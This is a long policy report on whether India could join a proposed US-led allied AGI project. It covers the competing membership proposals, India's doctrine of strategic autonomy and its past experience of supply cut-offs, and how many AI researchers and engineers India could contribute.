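# India as a prospective member of a US-led allied AGI project

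## What would an allied AGI project be, and where does India stand towards one?

An allied AGI project is a proposed joint effort by the United States and chosen partner states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. As of December 2026, no such project exists, and private companies still do most AGI development. The idea is set out in a handful of papers and essays, which differ on who would pay, who would make decisions and which states would be members. The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI, chip and mineral supply chains, which India joined in February 2026.

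India is an awkward case for all these schemes. It is the world's most populous democracy, with many engineers, a huge market and a long-running dispute with China. But it has no defence treaty with the United States, buys arms from Russia and follows a doctrine of strategic autonomy, which means keeping its major decisions free from other powers' control.

### The technology and the means of controlling it

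Definitions of AGI differ. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The definition matters because, under the draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal, an expert committee may have to rule on whether AGI has arrived. Members would then have at most five years to replace their interim agreement with a permanent one.

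A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer trains it by using specialised chips to process vast amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so theft is the first security worry for any shared project. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no AI company had yet reached the third of the five security levels used by RAND, an American research institute. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but resisting a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

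Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Belfield projected that by 2030 a single frontier training run could draw 5 gigawatts of power and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Very few countries can supply the hardware. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, put the Taiwanese firm TSMC's share of advanced AI chip fabrication at 90 per cent and noted that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce such chips. By O'Keefe's count, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value.

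Export controls, a state's limits on foreign access to goods, software or knowledge, turn that position into leverage. Washington has used them to keep advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. The Biden administration later wrote a global rule that, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), sorted countries into three groups: a small set of close US allies with almost no restrictions, a group under arms embargo that included China and Russia, and a large middle category. The rule covered the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect in May 2025. Any allied AGI project would still have to sort countries in some similar way and decide how to treat a friendly state that is not an ally.

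### Belfield's public-private partnership

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has worked out the idea in more institutional detail than most. Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in which the US government, allied governments and leading Western AI and chip companies would pool money to build very large compute clusters and train frontier models on the path to AGI. In a pilot, the partners would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, install them at a site in the United States guarded by US security agencies, and train one frontier model there. If the pilot worked, they would repeat it every year or two on a larger scale. In time the chip makers might sell their best products to the partnership first, or even exclusively, and private frontier projects would then merge into it.

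Belfield gives three reasons why the United States would want allies in an AGI project. First, allies can share the cost, which may run to hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Second, they have resources the United States needs: chip-making in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; AI talent in Britain and Canada; and cheap, plentiful electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Third, a government that must explain itself to partners is less likely to take a reckless decision in secret, and a rival such as China has less cause to fear a surprise attack. Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven desirable properties, using judgement rather than measurement. The allied project comes first on five, second on security and last on feasibility.

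The United States would hold most of the power in the partnership. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes in proportion to funding, and finds that each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the US government would make the main decisions and would notify or consult the other participants, who could object or leave.

The working model for an allied AGI project is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 combat aircraft. Lockheed Martin leads it, subcontractors in several countries make parts, and partners such as Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway share the costs. The partners fall into three tiers, which reflect how much each pays, how much technology it receives, which subcontracts it may bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. The programme is good evidence that states will pay into an American-run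 project on unequal terms, but it is weaker evidence about India, because those six partners were already treaty allies that relied on the United States for part of their defence.

Belfield uses "allies" to mean "liberal democracies such as" Britain, the EU states in NATO, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The paper never mentions India, but it doesn't rule India out either, since "such as" leaves the list open. Nearly every state on the list either controls a step in chip production or already shares secrets with Washington through NATO or the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. India does neither, though it could contribute money, talent and data, which Belfield also lists as needs. These are easier than the other needs for the United States to find elsewhere or buy.

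### Which membership lists include India?

Other proposals for building or controlling advanced AI leave India out of the core group, while those for coordinating technology policy among democracies either include it or hold a place for it.

Forethought's plan has nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes qualify because they already have arrangements for handling sensitive information, and the other four because their role in the chip supply chain gives them hard power. Forethought concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible one. Other governments may join later by buying equity, and voting power is proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such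 as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, bringing the founders' total to 67 per cent, just over the threshold. India could therefore buy votes, but they would affect major decisions only when the founders disagreed.

Under the same plan, countries outside the project count as "in good standing" if they agree to stop training frontier models. They receive cheap but restricted access, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. The plan distributes half of a 10 per cent equity reserve in proportion to population. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the whole project from this part of the reserve if every country qualified. To qualify, India would have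 to give up any frontier model of its own.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed two groups of countries. The inner group would develop superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) under a pact like the Quebec Agreement, by which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. It would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO and "other core democratic allies". The outer group would receive peaceful benefits if it gave up its own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. Aschenbrenner does not place India in either group. India is a democracy but has no alliance with the United States, so it fits the outer group more easily, unless he uses "allies" loosely.

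O'Keefe proposes a regulatory pact rather than a joint laboratory. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and deny advanced chips to states that stayed out. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they control the hardware, but most willing states could join. Benefits would go especially to members in the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and O'Keefe wants those countries to take the lead in saying what they need. Of all the AI schemes, this one is the most open to India, and it requires the least trust on either side because nobody has to share a training cluster.

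The proposal most favourable to India predates the current AGI race. An article in Foreign Affairs (2020) proposed a "T-12" of techno-democracies and included India among the twelve founders because of the global reach of its technology and startup sectors. The others were the United States, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Australia, Canada and five European states. A follow-up piece in Le Grand Continent (2021) still listed India among the natural participants. However, the T-12 was to be an informal group without a secretariat or a defence pledge. Its members would share information on supply chains, agree standards and perhaps fund some joint research, none of which would require them to trust India with their most sensitive technology.

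Jain, Kroenig and colleagues were more guarded in *From the G7 to a D-10* (2021). Their "D-10" would add Australia, South Korea and the European Union to the G7 group of rich democracies, and would admit states with both global influence and strategic like-mindedness. India, South Africa and Brazil might join, though not necessarily at the start, "if concerns over like-mindedness can be overcome". For India, the concern was evidently like-mindedness rather than influence. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, nevertheless invited India to the G7 summit of June 2021.

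The Council on Foreign Relations article *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* objects that a group of ten or twelve countries would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where the contest with China will largely take place. This is a fair objection to a group that sets standards, but a weaker one to a project that guards model weights, because each additional member is another place from which the weights could leak.

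Democracy does not settle the matter either. Miller, in *India, the United States, and Democratic Values in the International Order*, observes that American policymakers long regarded India as a natural ally, but that a close partnership became possible only after the Cold War and shared democracy did not drive it. Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, finds that India's technology policy does lean democratic. When Indian officials sought a foreign model for digital privacy after 2017, they looked to Washington and Brussels rather than Beijing or Moscow. But Xavier warns that such domestic choices do not determine India's foreign policy.

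### Four grades of participation

"Joining" can mean different things in these schemes, so this section distinguishes four grades of involvement. A full member has a vote on the project's main decisions. A junior member has guaranteed access or benefits but no vote and no veto. A customer has access that the United States, or the project, can revoke. An outsider has no access to the project's models and must rely on its own models or on those that others release.

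| Proposal | Britain or Japan | India, on the published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Junior member | Unnamed; outsider unless invited |
| Forethought | Full member | Customer if in good standing; full member if it buys voting equity |
| Situational Awareness | Inside the core alliance, voting rules unsettled | Probably a customer |
| O'Keefe | Core member of a regulatory pact | Member with a claim to benefits, which expulsion would end |

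On these definitions, even Britain and Japan would be junior members of Belfield's partnership, so junior status would not single India out. But India's government prizes its freedom of decision, and it may mind that status more than governments that have been US allies for decades.

The difference between a junior member and a customer depends on how reliable the member's "guaranteed" access is, which is partly an engineering question. Belfield describes two ways of sharing a finished model. The project could give users in partner countries remote access, which the operator could switch off, or it could send the weights to licensed bodies in each country, which would run the model themselves under monitoring. Holding the weights looks far safer for the recipient, but Belfield also discusses chips that slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital certificate. A model running on such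 chips in India could still depend on foreign consent. O'Keefe has the opposite worry, that a partner that can keep the chips and weights after breaking the agreement has little reason to honour it. Most of the features that would make India's access secure would therefore also make sharing risky for the United States.

Whether India belongs in an allied project, and at what grade, depends on two tests. First, India must add more than it puts at risk, compared with the alternatives to membership, since American companies can already hire Indian engineers and sell to Indian customers without India being a member. Second, India must be willing to accept the grade offered and its conditions, which in Forethought's version include ending any frontier training outside the project.

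## What does strategic autonomy forbid, and what does it allow?

Strategic autonomy restricts India less than the term suggests. Shyam Saran, India's foreign secretary from 2004 to 2006, defines it as the capacity to take "relatively autonomous decisions on matters of vital interest", and stresses that not every interest is vital. His essay appears in *India's Strategic Autonomy* (2026), a collection edited by Pankaj Saran and Raj Kumar Sharma. The doctrine has kept India out of mutual defence treaties and American bases off its soil, and has led its governments to refuse any outside limit on their nuclear arsenal. It has not stopped them from buying foreign weapons, admitting foreign inspectors or joining American-led groups. On that record, India could join an allied AGI project without abandoning the doctrine, provided the terms left decisions on its vital interests to the Indian government.

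### From nonalignment to multi-alignment

In September 1946, eleven months before independence, Jawaharlal Nehru told Indians in a broadcast that their country would be "not merely a satellite of another nation". According to the Sunday Star's report, *Nehru vows to spurn satellite role for independent India* (1946), he also proposed keeping away from "groups aligned against one another". This became nonalignment, the Cold War policy of joining neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. The policy still allowed India to take positions on international disputes. In a speech the Australian High Commission in New Delhi (1949) cabled home about, Nehru argued that India would do more for peace by taking its own stand in each crisis than by joining a fixed group. He also thought that leaning too far toward one side would cause difficulties inside India.

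India relaxed this policy when it was in danger. China defeated India in a border war in 1962, and two years later India signed a defence agreement with the United States. In 1971, as war with Pakistan approached and the United States grew closer to Pakistan and China, India turned to the Soviet Union. In the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* (1971), published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, India and the Soviet Union each promised not to join a military alliance against the other, not to help a third party fighting the other, and to consult immediately if either was attacked or threatened. India insisted on the clause about third parties and consultation, according to *Soviet-Indian Friendship Treaty, 1971-1984*.

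In the Lok Sabha's *Statement re. Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Cooperation between India and USSR* (1971), the foreign minister, Swaran Singh, assured parliament that the treaty strengthened nonalignment. The treaty's text gave him grounds for this, since Moscow promised to respect the policy and neither country had to fight for the other. But India gave up the freedom to join an alliance against the Soviet Union or take on any obligation incompatible with the treaty. Indian governments can evidently accept a binding restriction when the threat is serious and the partner offers something they need.

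The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed one of the two blocs and left "nonalignment" without an obvious meaning. Shyam Saran dates the term "strategic autonomy" to late 2005 or early 2006, when India was negotiating a civil nuclear agreement with the United States and wanted to make clear that the deal would not bind it on other questions. *NonAlignment 2.0* (2012), a report by an independent group of Indian analysts and policymakers, tried to update the older idea. The group expected several centres of power, so India would have to manage "complicated coalitions" rather than just stay out of a conflict between two blocs. It wanted to ensure that no other state could make India act against its own judgement. Ashley Tellis, an American strategist who had long promoted closer ties with India, objected in *Can India Revive Nonalignment?* (2012) that India needed ties with like-minded powers.

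The current version of strategic autonomy is multi-alignment, which means working with rival powers at once on chosen matters. S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, made the case for it in *External Affairs Minister's speech at the 4th Ramnath Goenka Lecture* (2019), published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. He divided Indian foreign policy into six phases and argued that the independent mindset behind nonalignment could now be better expressed through "multiple partnerships". He had some reservations about the label, conceding that multi-alignment "appears opportunistic", and warned that hedging can fail, as in 1962, when India did not get enough support from any side. By October 2025 he was stating the policy more firmly. The Institute of Economic Growth's summary, *EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar Address at the Kautilya Economic Conclave 2025* (2025), describes the aim as building as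 many productive relationships as possible while ensuring that none is exclusive or restrictive.

### The lines India has held

Strategic autonomy is logically compatible with an alliance. Kanwal Sibal, another former foreign secretary, points out in Saran and Sharma's collection that France coined the phrase in its military doctrine in the 1990s while it belonged to NATO. India, however, rules out alliances as a matter of policy. It avoids any obligation to fight for another state and, according to Tellis's *America's Bad Bet on India* (2023), rejects combined military operations outside a United Nations mandate. India trains with American forces but resists the integration that would let the two fight as a single force.

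Bases are a similar case. A 2016 logistics agreement lets Indian and American forces refuel and resupply at each other's facilities, but it gives the United States no base in India. Unlike Japan or South Korea, India does not ask for American troops to defend it.

The nuclear agreement of the 2000s best shows which outside controls India will accept and which it will refuse. In exchange for access to foreign fuel and technology, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and put the civilian ones under international safeguards. It refused any cap on the size of its arsenal or on further weapons development, because it considered the military programme vital. Forethought's requirement that countries outside the project stop training frontier models would be much closer to such a cap than to the safeguards, at least if New Delhi came to regard frontier AI as a vital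 interest.

### Why Indian officials expect to be cut off

India's wariness also has a technical history. Four episodes recur in Indian arguments for self-reliance, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, used American reactors and depended on enriched uranium that the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Four years later Congress passed a law barring nuclear exports to countries without international safeguards on all their facilities, a condition India would not meet. Congress fought over individual shipments, which became irregular and then ended, and France took over as supplier in 1982. Indian officials concluded that a supplier's legislature could change the terms of a long contract after India had built a power station that relied on it. US officials replied that India had changed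 the terms first by testing the device.

In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet organisation Glavkosmos. These engines burn very cold liquid fuel and are used to launch heavy satellites. The United States judged that the deal broke international rules against spreading missile technology, and in May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations. Russia withdrew the technology transfer in 1993 and sold India finished engines instead. The sanctions and the revised contract are well documented, but the US motive is disputed. Cryogenic fuel is hard to store, which makes the engines poorly suited to weapons, so many Indians suspected that the United States was protecting its commercial interests. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic stage until 2014.

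After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, American law required sanctions that ended most aid, arms sales and government credit. Washington also restricted exports to a long list of Indian companies and laboratories. This is the best documented of the four cases because the US government published the orders and the list. The episode was also fairly short. President George W. Bush waived most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, and within four years the two governments were negotiating nuclear cooperation.

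The evidence for the story about the 1999 Kargil war is much weaker. In the usual version, India asked for data from GPS, the American satellite navigation system, to locate Pakistani positions in the mountains, and Washington refused. The story circulates mainly through Indian press accounts and recollections from years afterwards, and no well-known published record shows a request or a refusal. The United States could not simply have withheld the ordinary signal from India alone, because anyone with a receiver could pick it up. Until May 2000, Washington deliberately made that signal less accurate for civilian users everywhere and reserved a precise, encrypted one for its own forces and approved partners. It is plausible but unproven that Washington refused India the precise signal. The story still matters politically because it is a standard justification for NavIC, the regional navigation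 system that India approved in 2006.

The three documented cases are enough to explain why India would distrust remote access to an AI model. In each, India depended on a continuing foreign supply, a dispute arose over weapons, and the supplier's government intervened. Sibal writes that the United States "did the most damage to us strategically until the nuclear deal". An American could fairly add that the nuclear deal still happened, and that Washington lifted restrictions once it wanted India as a partner.

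### The Quad and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in the same summer

India belongs to groups whose leading members regard each other as rivals. It is in the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia. It is also in BRICS with Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa and newer members including Iran, and it chairs that group in 2026. India is also a member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security group led by China and Russia that also includes Pakistan.

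In July 2025 the Quad's foreign ministers announced work on critical minerals, maritime law enforcement, ports, undersea cables and health emergencies. On 31 August Prime Minister Narendra Modi met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the SCO summit in Tianjin. India was due to host the Quad leaders' summit in 2025, but it did not take place that year.

In February 2026, the month India joined Pax Silica, External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar told the Munich Security Conference that India was "very much wedded to strategic autonomy" (Free Press Journal, 2026). In August he urged countries to "distrust and diversify" but said India would keep doing business with China (India's World, 2026).

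India can easily combine these memberships because none requires much of it. The Quad has no defence pledge, and India objects to what it calls the group's "securitization". BRICS and the SCO leave India free to dissent. A project that guarded model weights would require far more, so India's membership of all three groups is weak evidence that it could reconcile such a project with its ties to China and Russia.

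Multi-alignment has not protected India from pressure either. Suhasini Haidar, the diplomatic editor of *The Hindu*, recalls in Saran and Sharma's collection that India stopped importing Iranian and Venezuelan oil under American pressure during Donald Trump's first term. India gave up this cheap oil even though it remained formally free to decide for itself.

### China as a reason to move closer

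China gives India its strongest motive for working with Washington. In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died, and a four-year military standoff followed. India signed a geospatial data-sharing agreement with the United States in October 2020 and became more willing to work through the Quad. Washington also helped India monitor Chinese military activity along the border.

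The crisis also changed India's own debate about autonomy. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Autonomy and U.S.-Indian Relations* describes a "growing chorus" of Indians who see alignment with the United States as a way to protect their autonomy against China. Their reasoning is sound up to a point. If China could dictate terms at the border or in the Indian Ocean, India would lose far more freedom than it would by sharing intelligence with Washington. Shyam Saran likewise holds that India will not be a junior player in an Asia dominated by China.

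But proximity to China also makes India cautious. China is much stronger, the two countries share a long, unsettled border, and Pakistan, on India's other side, uses Chinese weapons. The border standoff with China pulled Indian resources towards the mountains and away from the sea, where the Quad partners most want India's help. If India joined an AGI project that Beijing considered hostile, China could retaliate by land, a risk that Britain, Japan and Australia would not face.

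### Tellis's case against the American bet

Since 2000, successive American presidents have strengthened India because they believed a stronger India would help balance China. In 2023, Tellis supported strengthening India but warned against counting on its help. He argued that India wants American technology and intelligence so that it can deal with China by itself, and does not believe that accepting them obliges it to give anything in return. If the United States and China fought in East Asia or the South China Sea, India would want an American victory but would probably stay out unless its own security were directly threatened.

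In *India's Great-Power Delusions*, published in mid-2025, Tellis went further and argued that autonomy harms India itself. He starts from the fact that China's economy is almost five times as large as India's. If India grows by 6 per cent a year and China by only 2 per cent, India's economy will be a little over half the size of China's after 25 years. If China manages 3 per cent, India's will be only about two-fifths the size. Tellis concludes that India will need the United States, since no other partner is both strong enough and sufficiently threatened by China. Yet he argues that India gives Washington reasons to hold back support by courting America's adversaries and promoting a multipolar world.

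Tellis argues that the United States will not cross certain thresholds in technology transfer and intelligence sharing while India keeps close relations with US adversaries. This claim, the most relevant to an AGI project, comes from an exchange with Indian critics in Rao, Jaishankar and colleagues (2025), *What Kind of Great Power Will India Be?*. Nirupama Rao, a former foreign secretary, argues that a country with nuclear-armed adversaries on two borders risks being drawn into great-power conflicts, and that flexibility is a rational choice while it builds its strength. Tellis replies that China and Pakistan already threaten India, so avoiding provocation has not made it safe.

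Dhruva Jaishankar, who runs the American arm of an Indian think tank, raises the objection that is harder to answer. In *The Nimble Power* (2025), he points out that Washington is the reluctant party, reconsidering its commitments even to treaty allies, and that "an alliance is not on offer", so India can hardly be blamed for declining one. Tellis replies that Trump will leave office while the rivalry with China will continue, and that earlier administrations sought an alliance-like relationship, which India declined.

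American opinion is divided too. Lisa Curtis, a former White House official, agrees with Tellis that a multipolar order would mainly help China, but she asks only that India put the Quad first in its foreign policy, without a security pact. Staniland (2023), in *2 recent pieces on Indian grand strategy*, doubts that the bet on India depends on tight alignment. Tellis once leaned toward this view. *New Delhi Remains Washington's Best Hope in Asia* (Tellis and Blackwill, 2019) urged a partnership based on common interests "without expecting an alliance of any kind".

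Tellis's main prediction remains untested because the United States and China have not gone to war, but India's conduct is consistent with it. India has refused to turn the Quad into a military arrangement, and Modi and Xi held a formal meeting in October 2024, months before India's relations with Washington soured.

The advice that India should tie itself to Washington has fared worse. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft with Chinese-supplied systems, which supports Tellis's view of India's weakness. But Trump then claimed to have mediated the ceasefire, which contradicted New Delhi's account, and moved closer to Pakistan. By August he had put tariffs of 50 per cent on Indian goods. Tellis had rightly warned that Trump might penalise India for its independent ties, but the penalty also gave Indians a new reason not to depend on American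 goodwill. Sumit Ganguly of Stanford University's Hoover Institution thought India's simultaneous outreach to Beijing was a mistake that would "not end well" (Business Today, 2025).

The claim about thresholds is only partly right. By Tellis's own account, Bush gave India a nuclear deal, Trump gave it sensitive intelligence and access to technology previously reserved for allies, and Biden gave it fighter jet engine technology. India obtained all of this without an alliance and while buying Russian arms. The United States has therefore loosened its limits on sharing considerably in twenty years, though none of those transfers carried a risk comparable to the theft of frontier model weights.

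## How much AI talent would India bring?

India would bring many engineers to an allied AGI project but very few frontier researchers, and American companies already employ much of the talent India has produced. Headline figures for Indian "AI talent" often combine three groups: researchers who advance frontier models, machine-learning engineers who build and adapt AI systems, and software workers who write and maintain ordinary code. An AGI project most needs the researchers, who are the smallest of the three groups in India.

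### Frontier researchers

The usual way to count leading AI researchers is to look at who gets papers into NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the American think tank MacroPolo, did this for the 2022 meeting, treating its authors as roughly the top fifth of the field. It sampled 186 papers with 867 authors and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. One-fifth of those with a first degree from India worked there in 2022, whereas almost none had in 2019. The size of this increase is uncertain, because MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 per cent for the full sample and a larger one for groups within it. Even if Indians made up a tenth of the sample, a fifth of them would be only about 17 people.

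According to IndiaAI, a government portal, 12 per cent of the most elite researchers in the 2019 edition of the tracker had taken their first degrees in India, second only to the United States. IndiaAI also reported that none of them worked in India. By 2022 India ranked third as a source of these researchers, according to The Secretariat (2024).

MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to the December 2025 conference and counted each paper's first author by the country where they work (MUFG, *The AI Weekly*, 2026). India had 28 of about 5,760, or 0.5%, compared with 1,810 in the United States and 2,152 in China. South Korea, with less than a twentieth of India's population, had 244. The Economist cautions that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories and may not appear at conferences, and including them would lower India's share.

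India ranks higher in broad counts of AI papers, which measure volume, than in counts limited to the most cited or selective work. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 7.6 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024 to India, slightly more than to the United States. But only four of that year's 100 most-cited papers had an author in India, compared with 46 for the United States. Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research* reports that India had 1.4 per cent of the papers at ten selective conferences between 2018 and 2023, which put it fourteenth.

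### Machine-learning engineers

India looks much stronger below the top tier of researchers. The AI Index uses data from Zeki, a firm that identifies people by visible output such as research, datasets and new models. Zeki found 50,460 "top AI authors and inventors" in India in 2025, behind 220,520 in the United States and just ahead of 48,520 in Germany. It did not count China. Many of those in India are probably engineers rather than researchers, since 18.5 per cent of them hold doctorates, against 42 per cent of the American group. That is about 9,300 people with doctorates in India and 92,600 in the United States.

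The totals depend heavily on how AI talent is defined, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports a Zeki figure of 322,000 top AI professionals in the United States, nearly 50% more than the AI Index figure.

*Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) used a language model to sort 1.6 million online career profiles by type of work. India had the most software and data professionals and the most people in non-technical AI jobs. The United States had the most AI researchers and engineers, though its lead was narrowing. The study also leaves out China, because the profile sites cover it poorly. It is the basis for the claim that India and the United States each have nearly a million AI specialists, a figure that includes people who could not train a model. Desmarais (2026) repeats the claim in *Which European countries are attracting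 the world's top AI talent?*

### Software workers

*The Country That Trains the World's AI Engineers* (Kankar, 2026) cites the largest figure, 2.36 million people working in foreign companies' engineering and service centres in India. These "global capability centres" also handle work such as finance and customer support, so not all of the staff write software.

India has a large supply of AI talent. It awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). LinkedIn users in India list AI skills at three times the global average rate, according to ThePrint, although these skills are self-reported. Suri (2025) judges in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* that most of India's AI talent is in the lowest of three tiers, among people who manage projects and install existing tools.

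### What membership would newly add

Indian membership would add fewer researchers than India trains, because the project could already recruit those working in the United States and other member states. On MacroPolo's figures for 2022, of every 100 leading AI researchers with Indian first degrees, 20 work in India and 80 abroad. If 65 of those 80 are in the United States and 15 in Britain, Canada and other likely member states, the project could recruit all 80 without India. Membership would then add at most 20 per cent of the group, and less in practice, since some of the 20 already work for the Indian laboratories of American companies. If India kept 35 of every 100, membership could add as much as 35 per cent.

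By The Economist's count, the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan together have 2,834 first authors, so India's 28 would add 1 per cent. By Zeki's broader count, India would add 13 per cent.

| Group | What the figure counts | India | United States | Increase if India joined Forethought's nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers | First authors at NeurIPS 2025 (The Economist) | 28 | 1,810 | 1% |
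| Machine-learning engineers | AI authors and inventors, 2025 (Zeki) | 50,460 | 220,520 | 13%, leaving out New Zealand, for which the AI Index gives no figure |
| Software workers | Staff of foreign firms' centres in India (Kankar) | 2.36 million | No equivalent | None: foreign firms already employ them |

The 13 per cent is a ceiling too, because an American company can open an office in Bengaluru, and many have.

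### Would membership secure the future supply?

An AGI project would run for years, so the future supply of researchers may matter more than the present stock. Pal and colleagues note that foreign workers make up 67 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, and the share of the American AI workforce with Indian first degrees rose from 15.6 to 19.0 per cent in a year. But Indian student arrivals in the United States have since fallen by 46 per cent. In Zeki's data, America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as they appear to be, the annual gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 310. America also trained about 30 per cent of top AI researchers until 2016 but has trained under 20 per cent since 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, from the University of Virginia's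 NSDPI.

The danger is real, but making India a member would address it only indirectly. The United States could admit more Indian researchers without bringing India into the project, and it could bring India in while keeping barriers such as the $100,000 fee for new H-1B work visas that it announced in September 2025. The European Union's January 2026 trade agreement with India came with a framework for the movement of professionals in 17 service sectors, including research, but no shared AI project.

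Researchers who have settled in America also tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment traced the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, and The Economist reports that 87 per cent of those based in America were still there in 2025. Most stayed despite years of suspicion, so Indian researchers probably will too, although they face longer waits for permanent residence.

The talent argument for membership is stronger for Indians already in the United States. If private laboratories merged into a guarded government project, as Belfield envisages, employees without American citizenship could lose their access. In the worked example, this could affect some of the 65, and those affected could easily outnumber the 20 in India. An agreement with India might let them stay, though the United States could also vet them individually, and security clearance would depend on more than their country's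 membership. The talent trackers do not show how many people this would affect, because they record degrees and workplaces rather than citizenship.

### Why research at home is thin

India spent about 0.64 per cent of its GDP on research and development in 2020–21, according to its government, while the United States spends about 3.5 per cent. Indian companies fund little more than a third of India's R&D. The country has many people with doctorates in absolute terms, but its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, still leans towards teaching. Launched in 2024, it supports over 8,000 undergraduates and 500 doctoral candidates. *Mapping India's AI ecosystem* (Cavaglioni, 2026) lists large private universities such as SRM and Vellore among the main sources of Indian AI papers, which may help explain why India publishes many papers but receives few citations.

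Higher pay abroad draws people away from India. The median software salary is $12,000 in India and $131,450 in the United States, and the government of Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, advertises the lower figure to investors. These salaries are for ordinary software staff, while frontier laboratories make offers in the millions of dollars to the few researchers they want.

Compute is scarce as well. The mission began by procuring 10,000 AI chips for startups, researchers and academics, and the government later expanded the pool to about 38,000. World capacity at the time of the 2026 AI Index was equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even if every chip in the Indian pool were an H100, the pool would be about 0.2 per cent of that capacity. Money alone may not attract top researchers, since Suri observes that they gather where others already work.

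India's efforts to bring researchers back have shown few results so far. A fellowship created in 2023 brings scientists of Indian origin home for only a month or two each year. In October 2025, Indian newspapers reported that the government was preparing a scheme to bring established academics back for longer, with grants to set up laboratories. A talent visa announced in December 2024 is for scholars from the G20 countries. There is no well-known published count of AI researchers who moved to India because of these programs, and the rise in retention that MacroPolo found predates all three.

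India still loses more AI talent than it gains, and its net outflow of 16.9 was the largest of any country in Zeki's 2025 data. If that figure is a monthly average, it amounts to only about 200 people a year, or 0.4 per cent of the Indian total, so "brain drain" overstates the current loss of people already established in the field. Most of the loss comes earlier, when graduates leave for a master's degree or doctorate. The outflow of skilled workers of all kinds is much larger. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) counts about 357,000 departures from India and 132,000 arrivals.

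China shows that stronger incentives can draw researchers home. By 2025, 28 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China, up from 12 per cent in 2019. Beijing offers returners more than $100,000 a year, research grants and help with housing. But the returners who spoke to The Economist cited a strong job market and interesting work among their reasons, which India would need years to match.

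### What coding agents do to the value of engineers

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. This reduces the value of India's largest asset, its programmers, because a laboratory that once needed a hundred of them may now need a lot of compute and a few people with good research judgement.

Evidence from the wider economy also suggests that AI will reduce the need for software developers. Studies collected by Stanford HAI put the productivity gain in software development at 26 per cent, which would let about 79 people do the work of 100. Much of this research measured assistants that suggest code, so it probably understates the effect of agents that finish whole tasks. A third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year, and software engineering is among the functions they expect to cut most. Pal and colleagues report that employment among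 American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024. Indian service companies have traditionally hired large numbers of graduates for this kind of entry-level work.

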